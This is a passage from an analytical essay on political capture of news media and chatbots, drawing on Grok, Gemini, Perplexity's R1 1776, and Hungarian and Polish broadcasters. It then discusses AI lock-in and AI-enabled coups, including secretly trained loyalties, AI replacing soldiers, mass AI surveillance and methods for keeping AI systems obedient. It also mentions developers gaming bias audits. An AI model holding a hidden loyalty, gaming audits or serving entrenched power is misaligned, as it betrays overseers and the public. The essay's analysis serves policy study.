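Musk complained that summer that Grok relied too much on the established media. In early July xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and insulting Polish politicians, including Donald Tusk, and Poland's digital affairs minister said he would report it to the European Commission. xAI deleted posts, apologised and said the faulty code had been live for 16 hours.

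These blunders were easy to see. A less obvious change the same week is more instructive. Grok had told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, as *The New York Times* later recounted. Nobody who saw only the second answer would have noticed anything odd.

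Other chatbots also reflect their owners' and developers' views, including views from other political sides. In February 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones, apparently because the company had overcorrected for a lack of diversity. This looks like bias, as defined earlier for newspapers, because Google had nothing to gain from the government by it. Grok's February 2025 instruction comes much closer to capture because it shielded a member of the government and its leader from criticism.

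An owner's influence can also spread beyond his own product. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that its chatbot, Grok, writes. Any company that collects web text to train models can include Grokipedia's articles, so one owner's chatbot may influence his competitors' models.

A government that relies on a privately owned chatbot for favorable answers can lose them if it falls out with the owner. This happened with newspapers in Hungary, where Lajos Simicska's papers stopped covering Orbán favorably when the two men fell out. Musk and Trump also fell out for some months in 2025.

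### Restoring a captured chatbot

How long a repair takes depends on where the slant is.

| Where the slant is | Who can remove it | How long it takes | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The company | Hours or days | One company's chatbot |
| The trained model | The company, or anyone if the weights are public | Weeks or months | That model and its copies |
| Text on the web | Nobody completely | Years | Every model that learns from it |

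The xAI cases show how fast a chatbot's instructions can change, so a new owner or policy could undo the repair as easily as a new minister can replace Poland's liquidators.

Perplexity, an American company, made one well-documented attempt to repair a trained model. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. A month later Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had trained further on about 40,000 questions covering some 300 subjects that China censors. Perplexity reported that the new version answered such questions and still reasoned as well as the original. The company had an interest in that result, and by choosing the subjects and answers it replaced one set of judgements with another.

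Refusals are probably the easy part of repairing a captured chatbot, since a developer can see each one and train against it. A slightly warm tone towards a ruling party is probably harder to correct, because it appears in thousands of ordinary answers, none of them clearly wrong. Waight and colleagues also cite research suggesting that it is hard to remove the effect of particular training texts without damaging the model.

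Repairing the web itself mostly means adding honest text, which is slow. Suppose a public broadcaster publishes the same amount every year. After 16 captured years and *t* independent ones, the captured share of its archive is 16 / (16 + *t*), or 80% after four independent years and 50% after sixteen. Hungary's broadcaster may take longer because its budget is shrinking.

Averages also hide that the problem is worst for questions about the past. New reporting adds to what the web contains about 2027, but hardly anyone will write new daily news about 2017, so chatbots will keep drawing on text from the Orbán years to answer questions about that period.

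Deleting the Hungarian broadcaster's old articles would be a mistake, because companies and archives already hold copies and researchers need the originals to show what the broadcaster did. Argentina's statistical office sets a better example with its warning about the years of false data. If the old articles stay online with a dated, machine-readable notice, model developers and readers can decide how to treat them.

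Chatbots that search the web before answering reflect changes in news coverage much sooner than those that don't, because they read current reports. Restoring a newsroom can therefore improve some of their answers within days, though recapturing it can make them worse just as quickly.

A restored chatbot should pass the same test of conduct as a restored broadcaster. This is easier to check with a chatbot, because nobody can make a newsroom cover the same event twice. A researcher can ask a chatbot about the same invented scandal twice, once with a Fidesz minister and once with a Tisza minister, and compare the answers.

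### Instructions, audits, sources and choice

Publishing a chatbot's instructions is easy and has already helped. Journalists could trace Grok's behaviour in July 2025 to the "politically incorrect" line because xAI had started publishing its instructions in May. But that same month users saw the new Grok 4 searching for Musk's own posts before it answered contested questions, and nothing in the published instructions told it to. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own, so it searched for its maker's. Publishing instructions therefore doesn't reveal habits that a model acquired in training. The European Media Freedom Act probably doesn't fill this gap, because its disclosure rules apply to media companies and are unlikely to cover a chatbot with no editor responsible for its answers.

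Outside audits can find those habits because they examine only the answers, not how they were produced. The 37-country study used about 134 questions per country, few enough for a university department to run every month. Language models judged most of the answers and may share the slant they are meant to detect, although in the China study a check against human judgements changed the results very little. Companies could also learn to pass the audits. Waight and colleagues note that a developer could remove the difference between languages, for example by translating every question into English behind the scenes, without removing the underlying influence.

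Hungary's Media Council could pay for chatbot audits and publish them, but it should not have the power to fine a company for a slanted answer, because a regulator like Poland's KRRiT under Maciej Świrski would find many answers to punish.

Developers could also give state-controlled outlets less weight in training. In Hungarian they would lose at most 3% of the pages. But if Hungarian resembles Chinese, most of the copied text is on other sites, and a filter based on web addresses would miss it. Somebody would also have to assign the labels and date them, so that TVP in 2019 and TVP in 2025 are treated differently. Even the present labels are open to dispute. In 2025 the database that Li and colleagues used reclassified the parent body of Voice of America from independent to controlled.

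A chatbot that searches the web could show sources from every side. Li and colleagues tested a similar approach with 720 questions about disputed territories and four models that are now old. Giving the models state media from all the rival countries made their answers more consistent across languages than giving them one country's media, but it also made the answers agree least with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of accuracy. Balancing propaganda from rival countries does not replace a reliable account.

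Many independent newsrooms have told AI companies' crawlers to stay out, which changes the mix of text that models learn from. Their choice is understandable when chatbots take their readers. In English-language web collections, the number of pages from independent public media fell several-fold from 2024, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Part of that rise comes from the new label for Voice of America's parent, but with the 2022 labels the share still rises from 33% to 82%. All state media together make up only about 0.2% of English text, so English answers are in little danger. The same choice would matter more in Hungarian. If Telex and 444.hu shut the crawlers out and the old propaganda stays open, models will learn about the period from the propaganda. Paying newsrooms to license their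 archives would solve this better than asking them to give the text away, and a public fund could buy licences for small languages that AI companies have no commercial reason to pay for.

Many people would answer all these worries by pointing to competition. Users can leave Grok for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, anyone can download and retrain an open model, and no single owner or government controls them all. This is a strong reply to the worry about a meddling owner. The changes to Grok didn't affect its rivals, and the contrast helped people see what had happened. By Besley and Prat's argument, paying to keep a story out of one chatbot is worthless if users can get it from another.

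Competition protects users much less against captured text, because rival chatbots learn from the same web. Suppose each of three chatbots has a one-in-ten chance of giving a slanted answer about a minister. If their errors are unrelated, all three will give the slanted answer only once in a thousand questions, and when one does, a user who compares them will nearly always see a disagreement. If the slant comes from text that all three learned from, they will all give the slanted answer one time in ten, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The audits found the same pattern in models from competing companies, which suggests that the second case is closer to the truth for questions in the languages of countries with little press freedom. For a Hungarian user, asking the same chatbot in English may be a better check than asking a second chatbot in Hungarian.

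Which chatbot people choose also depends on what they want from it. Most will pick one because it is on their phone or helps with their work, but some will pick one that agrees with them, as many of TVP's old viewers picked Republika. Already, 16% of people very far to the left and 15% of those very far to the right use chatbots for news, compared with 10% of people overall.

Open weights let outsiders repair a captured chatbot. A Hungarian university could take a downloadable model, train it further on the archives of independent newsrooms, and publish both the result and the list of texts. The university would face the question of who decides which voices to include, as Tisza did with the public media board. But a second university that disagreed could change the list and publish its own version the following month.

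## Whether AI could make capture permanent

A university can publish a rival chatbot only while the government allows it. PiS and Fidesz left some room for independent voices, and both eventually lost an election. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could let a government shut out such voices permanently, so that no later government would get the chance to restore captured media and regulators.

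### The lock-in argument

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the fullest version of this argument. It assumes the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. A group with enough power could then set up an institution that pursued a chosen goal for millions of years, such as honouring a religion, banning certain weapons, keeping decisions democratic or doing whatever a particular group of people would have wanted.

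Such an institution would have to preserve its goal. Founders have usually left written instructions, which help little when something new comes up. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. An AGI that had spent years learning its founders' views could answer such questions, and its memory would not fade, because computers can correct copying errors. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming corrupted. If the institution keeps three copies and trusts the majority, it goes wrong only when at least two are corrupted, which happens about once in 3,400 cases. With five copies, it goes wrong about once in 100,000. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far enough apart that a single earthquake could not destroy them all.

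To act on its goal, the institution would also need AI systems to do all the essential work, including commanding the military, because people have ambitions of their own. The systems would have to keep learning as the world changed, and learning might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often restarting the systems from a tested original, having several copies judge the same question separately, and having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. If an argument kept changing the systems' judgement, the institution could keep them from seeing it, even if that ended progress in philosophy.

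Finally, the institution would have to stop anyone from destroying or replacing it. The argument assumes that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic power, for example because most major powers agreed to create it. It would watch for people building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power. In the extreme case, a separate AI system would watch each person around the clock. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year, to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain has. Watching ten million people, about the population of Hungary, would have cost $876 billion a year, several times what the Hungarian economy produces. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade in the past, and ten years at those rates would cut the bill to between $146 billion and $3 billion a year. Finnveden and colleagues also think that much less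 surveillance would probably be enough.

They are confident about storing goals and suppressing rivals, but less sure that AI systems would stay faithful. That doubt matters less for a government that captures a broadcaster, because it does not need to preserve its goals for a million years. It would benefit as soon as AI could replace the people who might refuse its orders.

### How regimes have ended

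No government has lasted forever, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that past failures may be a poor guide to the future because AI could weaken or remove four sources of instability.

| Source of instability | Example | How AI could remove it | Its part in the defeats of PiS and Fidesz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government with AI to defend it would face no outside power | The EU put pressure on both governments but removed neither |
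| Ageing and death | Soviet and Chinese policy changed after Stalin and Mao died | AI systems do not age, and AI research might end human ageing | Neither party's leader died, though younger voters rejected Fidesz |
| Technological and social change | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | A dominant power with loyal AI could outmatch any group that gained from a new invention | YouTube helped Péter Magyar reach millions |
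| Rebellion from within | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop it | Loyal AI replaces the soldiers and officials | Magyar broke with Fidesz |

The list leaves out elections, which removed the governments in both Poland and Hungary. The argument therefore skips a step for countries like these, because a government like Orbán's would have to avoid losing elections, or stop holding real ones, before AI could preserve it.

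The economist Bryan Caplan had already asked whether totalitarian governments, which try to control every part of life, have fallen quickly by chance or because of their nature. He argued in a summary on Econlib (2005) that "succession is the key to longevity". The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's. Caplan thought that contact with freer countries demoralises the next generation of leaders. A totalitarian state could isolate its future leaders, but it would then fall dangerously behind those countries. He therefore most feared a world government, which would leave no freer country for comparison, and any technology that solved the succession problem.

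AI might solve it, since a ruler could hand power to a system that never ages and whose loyalty he has tested thousands of times. But death may matter less than Caplan thought. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which estimates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

In another post (Econlib, 2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% a century. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours considered the risk much lower in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, and put it below 1% in a later version. These numbers are guesses, as Caplan admitted, and they concern the whole world, so they are little help in estimating the chance that one country's government could use AI to stay in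 office for fifty years.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar deal with that smaller and nearer danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power has always needed many helpers, such as soldiers to take the buildings and officials to run the state, and some of them may refuse. AI that could do their work would remove this check. Davidson and his co-authors worry about AI systems that are loyal to a leader instead of the law, loyalties a developer has secretly trained into a system, and a small group with sole access to the most capable systems. An elected head of government could also seize power in this way.

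### Who changed sides

On 15 April 2026, three days after the Hungarian election, more than 90 journalists at the state news agency, MTI, wrote to the heads of the public media to demand impartial coverage at once. They wanted to choose which events to report, and how, by their "own professional principles" (Than, 2026, *Hungarian state news staff push for editorial freedom as Magyar vows shake‑up*). Nearly the whole newsroom signed, according to *Hungary's news agency wants its independence back* (The Brussels Times, 2026), and one editor anonymously described "dictatorial censorship". Anita Altorjai, who ran the public media company, asked the staff to wait patiently for new laws.

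The letter came after the vote, so it cannot have helped defeat Orbán. Magyar was also promising to suspend the state media's news, which gave the staff a reason to distance themselves from their managers. Some of them had probably wanted to write such a letter for years but had not risked it while Orbán looked secure.

Reuters reported that public television's tone also changed overnight, before Magyar took office. Republikon found that the evening news on M1 became more balanced in the week after the election, with more diverse voices. The old managers kept their posts until late June. Reporters may have started doing what they had long wanted to do, or managers may have been trying to please the next government, in which case the newsroom had simply begun to obey someone else, as software would.

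Hungary's new government still replaced the managers. By early June Magyar was calling on two chief executives to resign over instructions to discredit his party, according to XpatLoop's *CEOs of Public Media in Hungary Asked to Quit* (2026). *Ungarns staatlicher Rundfunk entschuldigt sich für Lügen unter Orban* (n-tv, 2026) reports that M1 apologized on screen in July, after newly appointed executives had arrived. In Poland, the government replaced TVP's managers within days, and several of the broadcaster's best-known presenters moved to TV Republika. Neither restoration depended on the old staff changing sides, although the Hungarian one was easier because many did.

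The most important shifts in loyalty came before the elections. In Hungary, Magyar left Fidesz and talked about it on camera, and many former Fidesz voters then chose his party. In Poland, PiS lost voters and had no partner to govern with. After that, nobody needed to rebel, but enough officials in both countries had to keep doing their jobs properly, including counting the votes, and the losers had to leave office.

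AI in the newsroom would have left fewer witnesses, though it would not have prevented any of this. Krisztina Balogh, a reporter for Hungarian public television from 2016 to 2018, wrote on Facebook about an order to find a doctor who would say on camera that migrants were dangerous because they spread disease. Her editors needed a willing doctor and a reporter, who could later describe the order. An editor with AI video software could invent the doctor without involving anyone else. Independent outlets would then have fewer insiders to talk to. Their reporting on corruption marked the end of the 2026 campaign, according to Nieman Reports' *How Hungary's Independent Media Held the Line*.

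AI would be far more dangerous in the police, the army or the election offices than in newsrooms. Journalists can embarrass a government by refusing its orders, but whether a defeated government leaves office can depend on whether soldiers obey it.

### A broadcaster that obeys its controls

Obedient AI would also help reformers. In August 2026, Press's *Wspólna sprawa. Po klęsce Viktora Orbána odzyskiwanie mediów na Węgrzech idzie opornie* described media recovery in Budapest as almost as slow as in Warsaw. Suppose that television in Arvenia, the invented country, produces its bulletins entirely with AI. The reformer could correct the news on her first morning by changing the software's instructions, and an opponent who beat her four years later could change them back just as quickly.

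A simple formula shows how much the faster repair is worth. Let *p* be the chance that a government which captures the broadcaster loses any given election, with elections every four years. On average it stays in office for 4 / *p* years. If it needs *k* years to capture the newsroom and its successor needs *r* years to repair it, viewers get captured news for

4 / *p* − *k* + *r* years.

| Situation | Chance of losing each election (*p*) | Years to capture (*k*) | Years to repair (*r*) | Years of captured news |
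|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human newsroom | 1 in 4 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| AI newsroom | 1 in 4 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| AI newsroom, slightly safer government | 1 in 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| AI newsroom, much safer government | 1 in 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The numbers are invented, and real governments don't face the same odds at every election. In the table, an AI newsroom spares viewers two years of captured news, but a small drop in the government's chance of losing more than cancels that gain. If no election can remove the government, captured news never ends, however quickly a successor could have repaired the broadcaster.

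AI's effect on *p* therefore matters much more than its effect on *r*. Fidesz lost despite its AI-generated videos, which suggests that cheap propaganda does not lower *p* very much. Evidence from China suggests that monitoring and censorship could lower it more.

Slow capture also protects a broadcaster in a way the table doesn't show. If capture takes longer than a government's term, the government may lose office before finishing it. South Korea's MBC kept its management through Yoon's presidency because a court suspended his regulator's appointments in time. An AI newsroom whose instructions a minister can change in a morning is unlikely to be rescued in time, so a reformer who inherits one should hire journalists as well as rewrite the instructions.

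When people run a newsroom, outsiders can at least see a takeover. Molnár (2026) reports in *„Tiszás sáskajárást” lát a Fidesz, reagáltak a közmédia vezetőcseréjére* that after Hungary's public media changed managers, Fidesz complained of a Tisza "plague of locusts" and of Tisza lawyers getting well-paid state jobs. Fidesz could make the charge, fair or not, because appointments are public. Software instructions stay secret unless the law requires the broadcaster to publish them and every change to them.

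Hungary's reform could make such secrecy more tempting. Pester Lloyd's *Ungarns Staatsmedien* (2026) says the reform writes independence into law while centralising control, and that up to 160 job cuts are expected. If AI replaced many of the remaining staff, a later government would need to control only the few people at the centre.

Instant repair also requires the new government to get control of the software. Outgoing managers might refuse to hand over the passwords. A developer might also have trained the model to favour the old ruling party whatever its instructions, the kind of secret loyalty that Davidson and his co-authors fear. The new government could switch to another company's model, though, which would still be easier than replacing a thousand employees.

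### From possible to likely

Finnveden and colleagues argue only that lock-in would be feasible, and accept that few people may want to build an institution they could never change. Still, they point out that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave, it will eventually enter one. A chance of 1 in 1,000 a year adds up to 63% over a thousand years. But the chance may not stay fixed, and a free society that had made itself very secure would also count as such a state.

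Rulers could secure their power for a few decades and extend that period later as their technology improved, so they wouldn't have to plan for permanent control from the start. Fidesz did something similar on a smaller scale when it gave its media regulators nine-year terms.

In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes further routes to lasting control, such as rulers who never die and people who alter their own minds so that their beliefs can't change. He is "not very confident" that these things will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to prepare for. He also puts the chance that AI will begin to improve itself explosively within ten years at more than one in three, which could bring several of these technologies in quick succession.

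The lock-in argument also depends on AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers intend, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a dominant institution would need to solve only an easier version of the problem. It would need only human-level systems, and it could use slow and costly safety methods because it could ban competing systems. If nobody solves the problem, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge, so failure would not bring ordinary politics back.

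That reply works for a world government, but a government trying to hold on to one country has competitors and would be in a hurry. How reliable its AI must be depends on the task. A captured broadcaster can tolerate a few false or clumsy bulletins, but an army that misunderstood its orders could destroy the government it served. Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 showed that Elon Musk's company could not fully control even a chatbot.

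Rival states are a bigger obstacle. The premise about suppressing rivals requires most of the world's powers to cooperate, so it fails for a single country. Hungary is in the EU, and its citizens could read foreign news and leave. Larger countries can isolate themselves better, but they then risk falling behind freer rivals, as Caplan described. A government could reduce that risk by having AI systems study foreign technology and then resetting them, which would avoid exposing its future leaders to foreign ideas. MacAskill adds that if defence became permanently easier than attack, powerful groups could keep what they held without conquering one another. Several lasting dictatorships could therefore coexist.

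Opponents inside a country also gain tools. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, says the internet and encrypted messages help rebels, though he sees a credible chance that technology will favour control overall.

Slow adoption may be the best reason to doubt that any of this is close. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. A government that wanted software to run its police, election offices and television would need years to install it, and would probably face an election before it finished.

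A captured institution might adopt AI faster than an honest one because it worries less about mistakes. But it might also delay, because its jobs are rewards for loyal supporters, and a party that replaced those workers with software would have fewer jobs to offer. Slow adoption gives voters, courts and legislators more time to limit how police and armies use AI, but it does not remove the danger.

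### Making free institutions last

The methods that could preserve a dictatorship could also protect free institutions. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to make an institution stable against everything except a few accepted sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. For a public broadcaster, this would mean protecting the rules for appointing and dismissing managers, while voters and editors remained free to change everything else. Forethought compares having AGI enforce a constitution to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, two framers of the American constitution, to decide what the document means.

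Much would depend on who wrote the rules that an AI enforced. Fidesz wrote Hungary's media laws in 2010. If an incorruptible AI system had enforced them and blocked every amendment, the Media Council's members would have served their full nine-year terms, and the reform of June 2026 would have been impossible. If Tisza gave its own rules to such a system now, the system would also preserve the governing party's power to reject the opposition's nominees to the public media board. Reformers would therefore need their opponents' agreement before making any rule hard to change, and they should leave voters a way to correct mistakes.

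A more modest system could check each of the broadcaster's appointments, budgets and software instructions against its charter and publish any breach, leaving courts and voters to decide what to do. It would be much easier to build than an AI that enforces a constitution, and much less dangerous if it went wrong, but a government could ignore it. Poland's coalition ignored a Constitutional Tribunal ruling in 2025 because PiS had filled the court with its appointees, and a future government could ignore the software by claiming that the people who trained it were partisan.
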